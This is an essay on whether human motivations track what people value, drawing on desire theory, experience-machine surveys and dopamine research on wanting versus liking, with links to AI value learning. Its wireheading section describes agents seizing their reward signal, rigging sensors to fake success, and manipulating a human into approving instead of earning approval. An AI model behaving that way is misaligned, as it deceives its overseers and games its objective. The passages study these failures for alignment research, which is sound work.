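# Do human motivations reliably point at what people care about, and what does that mean for teaching AI human values?

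## What does it mean for a motivation to point at something?

Motivation is whatever moves a person to act, and philosophers have mostly studied it under the name of desire. A desire is nearly always for something, such as a cup of tea, an end to a war, or a child's happiness. Most of these things lie outside the person who wants them, but the immediate causes of action are closer, and include sights and sounds, feelings, habits, and concepts learned over a lifetime. These causes usually lead people towards the things they care about, but sometimes lead them elsewhere. Philosophers and scientists of the mind study how reliable this link is, and what makes it a link to one thing rather than another. Some artificial intelligence researchers study these questions too, because they hope to build systems that learn what people value from their behaviour.

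A father whose grown-up daughter has moved abroad wants her to be happy. He can't see whether she is, so he has only her cheerful messages to go on. He feels relieved when one arrives, and between messages he keeps reaching for his phone. If a friend asked him what mattered, he would say his daughter, not the phone.

Each part of this story has its own term. Her happiness is the *object* of his motivation, meaning the state of affairs he cares about, as distinct from his evidence for it or his feelings about it. The cheerful messages are a *cue*, a perceptible sign that usually accompanies the object. His urge to check the phone is *wanting*, in a narrow sense measured by the effort or approach it produces, and the pleasure he gets when a message comes is *liking*. *Endorsement* is approval on reflection, which he gives to caring about her but not to checking his phone. A *preference* ranks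 one option above another, as when he would rather she were happy and forgot to write than miserable and wrote every day. A *reward signal* in his brain strengthens whatever thoughts or actions led up to it, which is probably why he reaches for his phone so often.

### Satisfied desires and satisfied people

On the standard view, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be the way the person desires it to be. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire, a difference philosophers call "direction of fit". This definition of satisfaction doesn't mention feelings, and Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, says explicitly that the person need not feel fulfilled.

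So the father can feel satisfied when his desire is not, and vice versa. If his daughter is lonely but writes cheerfully so as not to worry him, he feels satisfied even though his desire isn't. If she is thriving but a thief has her phone, his desire is satisfied, but he is frantic because he doesn't know she is well.

A desire may be fulfilled without benefiting the person who has it. Heathwood discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which someone meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never learns that the stranger did. Parfit found it implausible that the recovery makes the sympathiser's own life go better. One reply, which Heathwood has defended, is that only fulfilments a person is aware of can benefit them. Parfit and Heathwood can both accept that the desire was fulfilled, because their claims are about benefit.

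It is hard to say exactly what would satisfy a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might want to own a cup or to drink one, and soon or merely some day. She might also protest that she had not got what she wanted if the tea was stale or laced with arsenic. The father's desire is similarly unclear. He may never have thought about whether he wants happiness this week or over a lifetime, or whether happiness from a drug would count. He may also want the same thing in two ways. The encyclopedia mentions a father who desires his child's welfare partly for its own sake, which makes the desire *intrinsic*, and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise, which makes it *instrumental* as well.

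### Which daughter, and whatever makes her happy

There is a further ambiguity in "he wants his daughter to be happy", and philosophers mark it with two Latin tags. The usual illustration concerns belief. W. V. Quine noticed in 1956 that "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean either of two things:

- Ralph believes: ∃x (x is a spy). He thinks that there are spies, as most people do.
- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy). There is a particular person whom Ralph suspects.

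The upper reading is *de dicto*, about what is said, and the lower is *de re*, about the thing. A common test is to swap in another name for the same thing and see whether the sentence stays true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, Sally sees a man laughing across the room and thinks he is happy. She does not know that he is her brother. Sally believes of her brother that he is happy, though she would not put it that way herself.

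Desires can be read in the same two ways. On the *de re* reading, the father wants one particular woman, the one he taught to ride a bicycle, to be happy. On the *de dicto* reading, he wants whoever is his daughter to be happy. Normally we can't tell these desires apart. But if he learned that the hospital had swapped his baby for another, the two desires would point at different people, and he might well discover that he had both.

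The distinction also applies to what he wants for her. Suppose he believes that her music course makes her happy. He may want her to have whatever makes her happy, and currently think that is the course (a *de dicto* desire), or he may have come to want her to stay on this particular course (a *de re* desire). If she grows to hate music, only something new would satisfy the *de dicto* desire, but her staying on the course would still satisfy the *de re* one. Anyone trying to help him would need to know which desire he has.

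Quine himself distrusted the *de re* reading. Suppose Ralph knows Ortcutt both as the respectable mayor and as a man in a trench coat, doesn't realize they are the same man, and suspects only the man in the trench coat of spying. Quine thought it made no sense to ask whether Ralph believes *of Ortcutt* that he is a spy without saying how Ralph is picking him out. David Kaplan answered that the thinker must have a suitably vivid connection to the thing, and that a true description alone doesn't provide one. Philosophers still dispute this, but it suggests that a motivation might reach its object in two ways, through contact or through a description. The father has decades of contact with his daughter, but he picks out what is good for her only by the description "whatever makes her happy". That description can come to fit the wrong thing, or nothing.

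### What fixes the object?

Theories of desire disagree about which of the things that usually accompany a desire makes it a desire. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists three main answers: action, pleasure and reward-based learning. A separate tradition holds that it is the desired thing's seeming good. Each answer implies a different test for what the father really wants.

On the most widely held theory, to desire that *p*, where *p* is some state of affairs, is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring *p* about. The object of a desire is then whatever the person's actions would aim at, given their beliefs. Suppose the father learns that a flatmate has been writing the messages. If he books a flight, the object was her happiness, but if he asks the flatmate to carry on, it was the messages. The theory has trouble with people who are disposed to do things that they believe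 will bring about what they don't want. In Dennis Stampe's example, a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and this belief disposes her to serve that way, though she has no desire to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by defining a desire as a state whose biological function is to produce the relevant action, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. There are also desires that action cannot serve, such as a desire that a committee decide in one's favour regardless of what one does.

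On pleasure-based theories, to desire that *p* is instead to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that *p* and displeasure when it seems that not-*p*. The feeling depends on how things seem, but the object of the desire is still *p* itself, so a father delighted by false messages still has an unsatisfied desire. Galen Strawson supports this kind of view by arguing that we can conceive of creatures that cannot act but would still be pleased or displeased by how things turned out, and that would seem to want what pleased them. Many philosophers object that pleasure is an effect of getting what one wants, and so is separate from the wanting. Timothy Schroeder adds that in mild depression pleasure fades more than desire does. A mildly depressed father may feel little relief at good news but care about his daughter as much as before.

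On good-based theories, to desire that *p* is for *p* to seem good to you. The simplest version makes desire a belief about goodness. David Lewis showed that a precise form of this idea is inconsistent with a familiar version of decision theory, because rational belief and rational desire respond differently to new information, though others have defended different formulations. Stampe and Graham Oddie treat desire as closer to perception, like seeing a face as a particular person's. On their view, the object of the father's desire is whatever appears good to him. Rats are a puzzle for good-based theories because they seem to want to get away from cats, yet it is doubtful that anything seems good to them.

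Schroeder's own theory, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), starts from neuroscience. On this theory, to desire that *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning, the largely unconscious process by which a reward signal, carried in the brain by dopamine, strengthens what came before it. Action and pleasure are ordinary effects of desire, not part of what desire is. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a representation counts as an intrinsic desire when it can keep triggering the signal without depending on its association with something else. By this test, if the chime of the father's phone kept triggering the signal after he knew that it no longer brought news of her, he would have acquired a second desire, for the chime itself.

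One problem with the theory is that it allows a creature that can neither move nor feel to have desires. The reviewer also objects to Schroeder's handling of appetite. Because a desire for food comes and goes with hunger, Schroeder classes it as instrumental, serving standing desires for steady levels of blood sugar and the like. The reviewer thinks it is a stretch to say that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants only those steady levels for their own sake. They disagree about whether the child's motivation points at the roll or at a physiological set-point.

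Some philosophers don't choose one element and instead treat desire as a combination of several. On Agnieszka Jaworska's account, for example, caring about a person combines motivation to act for their welfare, attention to how they are doing, gladness or distress at their prospects, fear when they are in danger and relief when the danger passes. The father plainly qualifies. But if these parts pointed at different things, the account would need a way to determine which of them he cared about.

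All the definitions above explain what makes a state of mind a *desire* that *p*, but they mostly assume that something already makes it about *p*. Explaining what makes it about *p* is a good part of the difficulty with pointing.

### Three ways to miss

Call whatever in a person's mind directs their motivation at an object a *motivational pointer*. The father's concept of his daughter's happiness is one.

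A motivation can miss its object by attaching to a cue instead. After a year of chimes and relief, the father might come to want cheerful messages for their own sake, and stop asking questions that could get a sad answer. The messages would then be a *proxy*, something he pursued in place of the object because the two usually go together. Reward learning makes this kind of shift easy, but the shift is not necessarily an error. Schroeder uses the same mechanism to explain how a young child comes to want its mother's presence for its own sake, which few people would call a malfunction. The child at first wants only a full stomach and a dry bottom, but its mother's arrival so often precedes both that it comes to want her presence too.

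People can also keep wanting something they no longer like or endorse. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking depend on distinct neural processes, so an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. The father may keep checking his phone every few minutes long after it has stopped giving him any pleasure. A person can also have a desire they don't endorse, like Harry Frankfurt's drug addict, who desires the drug and also desires not to desire it. Parfit imagined offering someone an injection that would cause a powerful craving each morning for another dose, along with a lifetime's free supply. Every craving would be satisfied, but he believed that few people would accept. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something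 from wanting it in a merely behavioural sense, which is just being disposed to try to get it. The morning cravings in Parfit's example seem to be the behavioural kind.

The concept may also match nothing real. Suppose the father wants his daughter to find the calling she was born for, but there are no such callings. Better evidence about his daughter would not help him, because nothing in her life is the thing he has in mind. The man with the forged messages, by contrast, is mistaken about the condition of something that exists. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts.

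Calling any of these a miss requires a standard to measure the motivation against, and there are several. One is biological function, meaning what the motivation evolved to achieve. Carruthers argues in *On Valence* that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent adaptive value, and if so, a feeling can misrepresent it. A second is what else the person wants. The phone habit misses by this standard because the father loses sleep and learns little about his daughter. A third is reflection. Richard Brandt proposed testing which desires bear on a person's well-being by asking whether they would survive what he called "cognitive psychotherapy", and others ask what the person would want if fully and vividly informed. The last is what is actually good. According to a summary in Philosophy News, Allan Hazlett thinks a desire is accurate only if its object is good.

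The same man's motivation can meet one of these standards and fail another. If his daughter is adopted, his devotion might count as a misfire by a crude biological standard, but it is hard to see why it would by any of the others. Whether any of these standards is correct depends on whether there is a fact about what a person really values.

An observer would struggle to infer the father's values from his behaviour. The father looks at his phone forty times a day and smiles at some of what he finds, which could reflect a desire for his daughter's happiness, a desire for messages, a desire for relief, or a compulsion he would gladly lose. Choosing between a happy daughter who never writes and a miserable one who writes cheerfully would separate the first two, but he is unlikely ever to face that choice. Sotala objects that the economists' concept of preference treats the chooser as a black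 box. He cites a task in which children receive the treats from whichever tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, so a record of their choices alone would show a preference for fewer treats.

The word "pointer" comes from programming, where it means a stored address for something held elsewhere. It reached this debate through Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher. Wentworth credits Demski's posts for the name but allows that the two of them might not mean quite the same thing by it. Wentworth's pointers are latent variables, which are quantities in a person's picture of the world that the person infers but never observes, such as how happy a distant daughter is. To that person, these feel like real things in the world. In 2020, Wentworth described the problem as saying which real things they correspond to, if any.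 A motivational pointer is a looser notion, since a habit or a craving can direct someone's motivation without any such variable behind it.

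## Do people care about things themselves or about how things seem to them?

Suppose someone offers the father a machine that will stop his worrying by giving him, for the rest of his life, the experience of a thriving daughter, with visits, phone calls and eventually grandchildren. He won't remember choosing it. His actual daughter will carry on living abroad, and he will never hear from her again. He should accept if he cares about having a daughter who seems happy to him, but if he cares about her actual happiness, the machine does nothing for it.

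The offer is a domestic version of a famous thought experiment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists stimulating the brain of someone floating in a tank, who would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. His 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, closes some loopholes. The choice is for life, users forget making it, and friendly beings from another galaxy offer machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. The argument then runs:

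1. If all that matters to people is how their experience feels from the inside, they have no reason to turn down a life that would feel better.
2. Life in the machine would feel better.
3. People do have reason to turn the machine down.
4. So something matters to them besides how their experience feels.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Nozick defended that premise by saying that people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, he said, and someone floating in a tank isn't any particular sort of person.

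Philosophers have mostly used the argument against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. But people can value contact with reality without its being good for them, so their valuing it doesn't by itself refute hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recasts the argument as an inference to the best explanation, suggesting that perhaps so many people value reality because it is valuable. This problem matters less here, because the question is what people care about, whether or not it benefits them. It still matters whether they would really refuse, and why.

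### Who would plug in?

In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) presented Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 84% preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine had ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, which found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

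In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer. He asked 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each version, whether they would leave if they learned that they were already in a machine. Of those told nothing about their real life, 54% would leave. Of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% would. Only 13% would leave if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, a figure that some accounts quote as if it were the whole result. De Brigard attributed the results to *status quo bias*, an inappropriate preference for things staying as they are. In a further version, he added that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay.

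Status quo bias can't be the whole explanation. If it were, people should be about as reluctant to leave the machine as to enter it. But 84% of Weijers's students stayed out, while only about half of De Brigard's stayed in, excluding those who would have left it for prison. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different and De Brigard never gave his students the original scenario.

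Weijers tried to remove status quo bias altogether. His students advised a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed his time in the machine much more. Of 77 students, 55% chose the machine for him, compared with 16% in Nozick's scenario. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers attributed 12 percentage points of this roughly 40-point shift to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. An earlier run had also put the status quo effect at 12 points. So the bias is real, but it explains less than a third of the shift.

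Even the 55% may care about reality, since the machine also offered Boris far more pleasure. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) made the two lives equally pleasant, and 73 of 81 online participants said that Boris should choose the real one. Critics object that participants couldn't answer "it makes no difference". Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting they would have chosen that answer. A better objection is that Boris didn't have to give up any pleasure to choose reality. Someone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should then choose it, so the result can't show how much the participants cared about it.

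Some answers that well-being researchers treat as noise are good evidence about whether people care about things themselves. One philosopher in Löhr's study would stay out of the machine because "Gf would be sad". That is a moral reason, so it is out of place in an experiment about one's own well-being. But once inside the machine he would never know that she was sad, so he must care about her and not just about his experience of her. Surveys that tell people to ignore their families exclude this kind of caring from their results.

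### Reality, or particular people?

Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who decline to leave the machine may not be showing bias. They would lose the people and places they know, and it is rational to hold on to those. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter. Of 140 American adults, 42% said they would enter a machine that simulated enhanced versions of all their favourite people. A second group of 101 was also told that their families and friends had all entered their own machines and could never be reached again. In this group, 68% said they would enter.

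Weijers concludes that people want the *experience* of continuing relationships more than they want reality. The results fit at least as well with the view that people care about relationships with the actual people in their lives. Both groups could have had the experience in the machine, with extra pleasure, but only one group would have left the actual people behind outside. That seems to have mattered to about a quarter of respondents. Conformity might explain some of the difference in responses, since a machine that all one's friends have chosen sounds safer.

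Even young children can be so attached to a particular object that they won't accept a perfect copy in its place. In 2008 the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged about three to six a "copying machine", a conjuring trick with two boxes that seemed to duplicate objects. Children were fairly willing to take the copy of an ordinary toy. Those who had brought a blanket or soft toy that they slept with mostly wanted the original back, and a few wouldn't let the machine copy it at all. In a second study, children often valued an object above its copy if they were told it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, but not if it was valuable for another reason. A child might reject a copied blanket because they suspect it would smell wrong, but that doesn't explain the second study's result.

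Adults treat art similarly. George Newman and Bloom ran five experiments, published in 2012, in which people read about original objects and exact duplicates. They concluded that people value an original painting more because it is the product of a unique creative act and because the artist physically touched it, neither of which is visible in the canvas. Resale value could also explain the preference, but that would leave open why buyers pay more for originals.

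With people the preference is stronger, and philosophers have found it hard to justify. If the daughter died and a scientist built an exact replica of her, with the same looks, jokes and apparent memories, a father who loved her for her qualities would have lost nothing. Yet most people would say that he had lost her. Niko Kolodny answers that love responds to a relationship, and the day-old replica has no history with the father. Robert Kraut compared love to a proper name, which stays with its bearer even if someone else comes to fit the description. On that view the father's love is *de re*. Someone who believes that people survive wherever their memories and character do could reply that the replica *is* his daughter. The two sides would then disagree about which individual the replica is, but they can agree that he cares about an individual.

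He still has to recognise her, and Capgras delusion shows how much can depend on a single cue. People with the delusion say that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. They can identify the face, but in 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that they lack the emotional response that normally comes with recognition. In 1997 they and their colleagues measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in five patients, and found that it rose no more for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones. Some people with face blindness show the opposite pattern, responding to familiar faces they can't consciously identify. The missing response probably doesn't cause the delusion by itself, because some patients with frontal brain damage also lack it and don't believe in impostors. Many researchers therefore think that people with the delusion also have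 a fault in how they assess strange ideas.

The Capgras delusion is evidence for both answers. A patient who lives with someone exactly like his wife, and worries about where his wife has gone, wants more than her appearance. Yet his sense of being with her seems to depend on a feeling that an experience machine could supply. He cares about the woman herself, but his motivation depends on that feeling to identify her.

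### Why refusing can make sense

Inside the machine, the father would be completely satisfied. He would be sure that his daughter was happy, and he would never regret his choice. Whether this is a reason to enter depends on how he evaluates his options beforehand. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes two ways an artificial agent could evaluate its options. A *reward-predicting agent* forecasts the reward signal it will receive and takes whichever action maximises it. A *present-value agent*, which Demski calls an observation-utility agent, forecasts the futures its actions would lead to and scores them with its current values, regardless of what score its later self would report.

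Suppose the daughter has a 70% chance of being happy if her father is in her life and a 50% chance if he isn't. Let her score be 10 if she is happy and 0 if she is unhappy. His reward signal matches her actual score if he stays outside the machine, and is always 10 if he enters it.

| | Stay out | Enter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is happy | 70% | 50% |
| Expected reward signal | 7 | 10 |
| Expected score by his present values | 7 | 5 |

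A father who chooses by predicted reward scores entering at 10 and staying out at 7, so he enters. If he chooses by what he values now, entering scores only 5 and he declines, even though he knows exactly how blissful he would be.

Most people presumably care about their own pleasure too. Suppose the present-value father adds half his expected reward signal to his score, to stand in for pleasure. Staying out then scores 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 and entering scores 5 + 5 = 10, so he narrowly declines. If life outside were wretched and his expected pleasure there fell to 1, staying out would score only 7.5 and he would enter, much as De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison. If instead his daughter had gone into a machine of her own, he could no longer affect her chances. With those chances at 50% either way, staying out would score 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 against 10 for entering, so he would enter,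 like most of Weijers's second group. His values are the same in all three cases, which shows that people can change their answers from one scenario to the next while still caring about things themselves.

Using present values is not enough on its own. If the father valued cheerful messages for their own sake, his present values would lead him to enter a machine that supplied them. Demski describes a system that learns to recognise bridge-building through a camera, and so has an incentive to play itself a video of bridge-building. To avoid this, its values have to apply to its world-model (its internal picture of what exists and how it behaves) rather than to what the camera shows.

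### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

*Wireheading* is manipulating the signal that indicates success instead of achieving the success itself. A reward-predicting agent has an incentive to seize its own reward signal. Demski calls this the *easy problem* of wireheading, because switching to a present-value agent removes the incentive. A present-value agent uses its current values to judge any plan to tamper with them, and by those values it has nothing to gain.

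The *hard problem* arises when nobody can write the values down and the agent has to aim at whatever a human wants. Such an agent may find it easier to manipulate the human into approving than to earn the approval. A household robot that aimed for a father to approve of how his daughter's life was going could help her, or it could forge messages from her. Giving the system more examples doesn't solve this. If people teach it what a bridge is by labelling cases, the hypothesis "whatever the people labelled as a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and no further label can count against it. Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases, including bridges in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. For that to work, the system would have to explain its world-model in terms people understand.

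Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make an agent that learns its goal from rewards without being tempted to fake them. They assume that there is a true utility function, a rule giving every state of the world a number, which the agent doesn't know. Rewards are evidence about it. The agent scores an action *a* by

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s),

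summing over states *s*, rewards *r* and candidate utility functions *u*. B stands for its forecasts of states and rewards, and C for its beliefs about which utility function is the true one. This does not help by itself. The agent's beliefs about *u* always adjust to fit the reward it sees, so the formula reduces to expected reward, and the agent behaves like an ordinary reward-predictor.

One of their examples shows how this goes wrong. A chess-playing agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. It could instead reach a neutral position, which is worth 0 either way. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and rig its sensor to read +1. It will then be certain that losing was the goal all along, so the plan scores 1.

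Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which the agent's forecast of each reward matches what its current beliefs about the goal imply, or B(r | s) = C(r | s). If the agent fixed the sensor at +1, it would forecast +1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the goal give +1 only a one-third chance, so it isn't allowed to do this. Under this rule the score becomes Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), which depends on what the agent believes about the goal before it acts. Losing now scores ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, and the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it gets. In their analogy, you should learn that there is milk in the fridge from seeing it, not from deciding to look.

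In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-predicting agent always chose a state where its sensor falsely reported the maximum. Under most settings, the rule restricted the new agent to states where the sensor was accurate. The proof covers only one action followed by one reward. The designers must also give the agent suitable initial beliefs about the goal, which may require finding some situations where they know the sensor is accurate. The model treats the true utility function as fixed, so it offers no protection against a robot that changes what the father wants.

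### The hedonist's reply

An agent like this learns from reward what to aim for, without aiming at reward. This possibility bears on a hedonist reply to Nozick. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people prefer reality because of pleasure, which shapes all our desires. Perhaps it does, but how a desire formed doesn't settle what it is a desire for. The father may have come to care about his daughter through thousands of small pleasures, and he may now choose whichever future he finds more pleasant to think about. In G. E. Moore's terms, a pleasant thought moves him, but it needn't be the thought of a pleasure. A weaker version of Silverstein's claim is harder to dismiss. Some people may refuse a lifetime in a tank just to avoid the upset of signing up for it, as they put off going to the dentist.

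Other hedonists can accept that people care about things themselves. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that people rank a real life above an identical simulated one partly for moral reasons, because the real life contributes something to the world. If so, the ranking is weak evidence of what is good for the person living that life. These hedonists can agree that the father cares about his daughter herself and deny only that he benefits from happiness of hers that he never sees.

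The surveys don't support the idea that nearly everyone would refuse the machine, or that contact with reality outweighs any amount of pleasure. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence the refusals, and points to users who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. But the other people in Second Life are real, so its users may still care about real people. The evidence for a general love of reality is fairly weak, since people readily give up reality for enough pleasure or when their friends have gone. The evidence is better for attachment to particular people and things, since children reject perfect copies and some adults would enter the machine only once nobody they loved was left outside.

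## When does wanting come apart from what people like or endorse?

The father may care about his daughter herself and still keep checking his phone while she is on a long flight and can't write. If he neither enjoys the checking nor approves of it, his wanting has separated from both liking and endorsement. Experiments on rats show in some detail how wanting can separate from liking. Rats can't report what they endorse, so the evidence about endorsement comes from people and is messier.

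### How a cue comes to pull

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how Berridge's experiments changed that view. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking from their faces. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the reward areas of some rats' brains. These rats never ate or drank on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when sugar solution ran into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them pursue and eat more food, but did not make them lick their lips more.

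Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting but not liking. On their theory, when a cue such as the smell of frying onions repeatedly comes before a reward such as food, the brain learns to associate the two. The smell then sets off a burst of dopamine, whose size depends on what the brain has learned and on its present state, which hunger, stress and drugs can affect. The burst makes the smell and the food grab the person's attention and draw them closer, a property called *incentive salience*. For a short while, the person will work harder to get the food. The pleasure of eating it depends on other chemistry, including the brain's own opioids.

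Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means a motivation that needn't involve conscious desire. In one experiment that Terry Robinson and Berridge discuss, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too weak for them to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried each about equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

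The theory of addiction adds that, in some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-react to drug cues, and this *sensitization* can last for years after they stop. Their wanting then grows even if their liking stays the same or fades. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over, which is hard to explain if addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal, as an older view holds. The theory also fits how much craving depends on circumstances. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, but begin to as landing approaches.

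Evidence from people supports the split between wanting and liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, can be apathetic about rewards and still rate the pleasantness of milkshakes normally. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls prefers a more unified account. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* explains his theory that the brain specifies certain things as goals, and that this single specification makes an animal both work for them and feel good on getting them. Evolution would then need to specify each goal only once. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because one goal could drive two mechanisms, and damage to one would leave the other working. Rolls's account better explains why wanting and liking usually go together.

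### Attraction to the sign

Suppose a lever slides into a rat's cage for eight seconds, and then food drops into a tray away from the lever. The rat gets the food whatever it does. Some rats, called *goal-trackers*, go to the tray and wait. Others, called *sign-trackers*, go to the lever and handle it until the food arrives.

In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) used this difference to study what dopamine does. They studied two lines of rats bred over twenty generations for how actively they explored a new place. The active line reliably became sign-trackers and the quiet line goal-trackers. Both lines learned equally fast, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. But the sign-trackers worked harder than the goal-trackers to make the lever appear by poking their noses into a hole, even though no food followed.

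The team then recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area of the brain, over six days of training. In sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine shifted from the food to the lever, whereas in goal-trackers the food kept producing a burst throughout. Each group had only five rats, but ordinary rats from neither line showed the same two patterns. In another experiment, the rats trained for seven sessions on a drug that blocks dopamine, then had an eighth session without it. In that session, the sign-trackers showed no attraction to the lever. The goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as rats that had never had the drug, so they had learned what the lever predicted while their dopamine was blocked.

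A later experiment complicates this result. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that blocking one type of dopamine receptor, D1, impaired the learning of both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. The other main type, D2, was needed for learning to approach the lever (sign-tracking) but not the tray (goal-tracking). So dopamine plays some part in both kinds of learning, though sign-tracking depends on it more.

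A sign-tracker goes for the food when it comes, but it also goes for the lever, so it seems to want both, much as the father might come to want the chime of his phone. By Schroeder's test, the rat desires the lever for its own sake only if its attraction to the lever no longer depends on the food. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that sign-trackers keep approaching the cue after the food has lost its value to them. However, *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that more recent work has contested this, so it is unclear whether the rat comes to want the lever itself or wants it only as a stand-in for food.

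It is also unclear how well the distinction applies to people. In *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol*, Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 159 young drinkers while one shape on a screen predicted that a coin would appear on another. Sign-trackers, who looked more at the predictive shape, also tended to look slightly more at pictures of alcohol than people with a mixed pattern did, but no more than goal-trackers did. The same laboratory had earlier found that sign-trackers drank more, but this time it found no reliable difference in drinking. The coins were worth only points towards a badge, which may have been too dull a reward to make the cue very attractive.

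### A cue for something disgusting

If wanting were just a memory of past pleasure, a cue that had only ever preceded something unpleasant could never become attractive. Mike Robinson (not the Robinson cited earlier) and Berridge tested this on twelve rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). One lever appeared before a squirt of sugar solution into the rat's mouth, and another before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats soon learned to back away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

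After at least fifty such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without anything to taste. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They treated the sugar lever as before and kept ignoring a third lever that predicted nothing. Once their salt levels recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

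Mike Robinson and Berridge describe the pull of a cue with a formula:

Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is what the rat has learned about the cue s, and κ (kappa) is the present state of the brain's reward system relative to its state during training. V(s′) is the expected return from whatever comes next, and γ discounts it for coming later. In the training state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull is just what the rat has learned. If r is −3 and nothing follows the cue, the pull becomes positive once κ exceeds about 20, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The formula has to add the logarithm because multiplying −3 by such a large κ would only make the lever more repulsive. But adding the same log κ to every cue would also have made the other two levers more attractive. The brain must apply the change to salt cues specifically, and the formula doesn't explain how.

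The rats' wanting matched what they were about to like, not what they had liked in the past. When the salt water came later that day, they licked their lips at it forty times as much as they ever had, and most had already made some of these movements at the lever. The lever attracted them before any experience could have taught them that they would like the salt water. In earlier studies, rats lacking salt did not repeat actions that had once earned it until they had tasted it again, which suggests that a cue's attraction can change faster than an animal's plans.

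Dopamine's role in this is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt.

### Attraction to an object that hurts

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) reported a much more extreme separation of wanting from liking in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They used a virus to make neurons in rats' central amygdala, a region that helps give things their emotional significance, respond to laser light. They then put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire. The laser switched on whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

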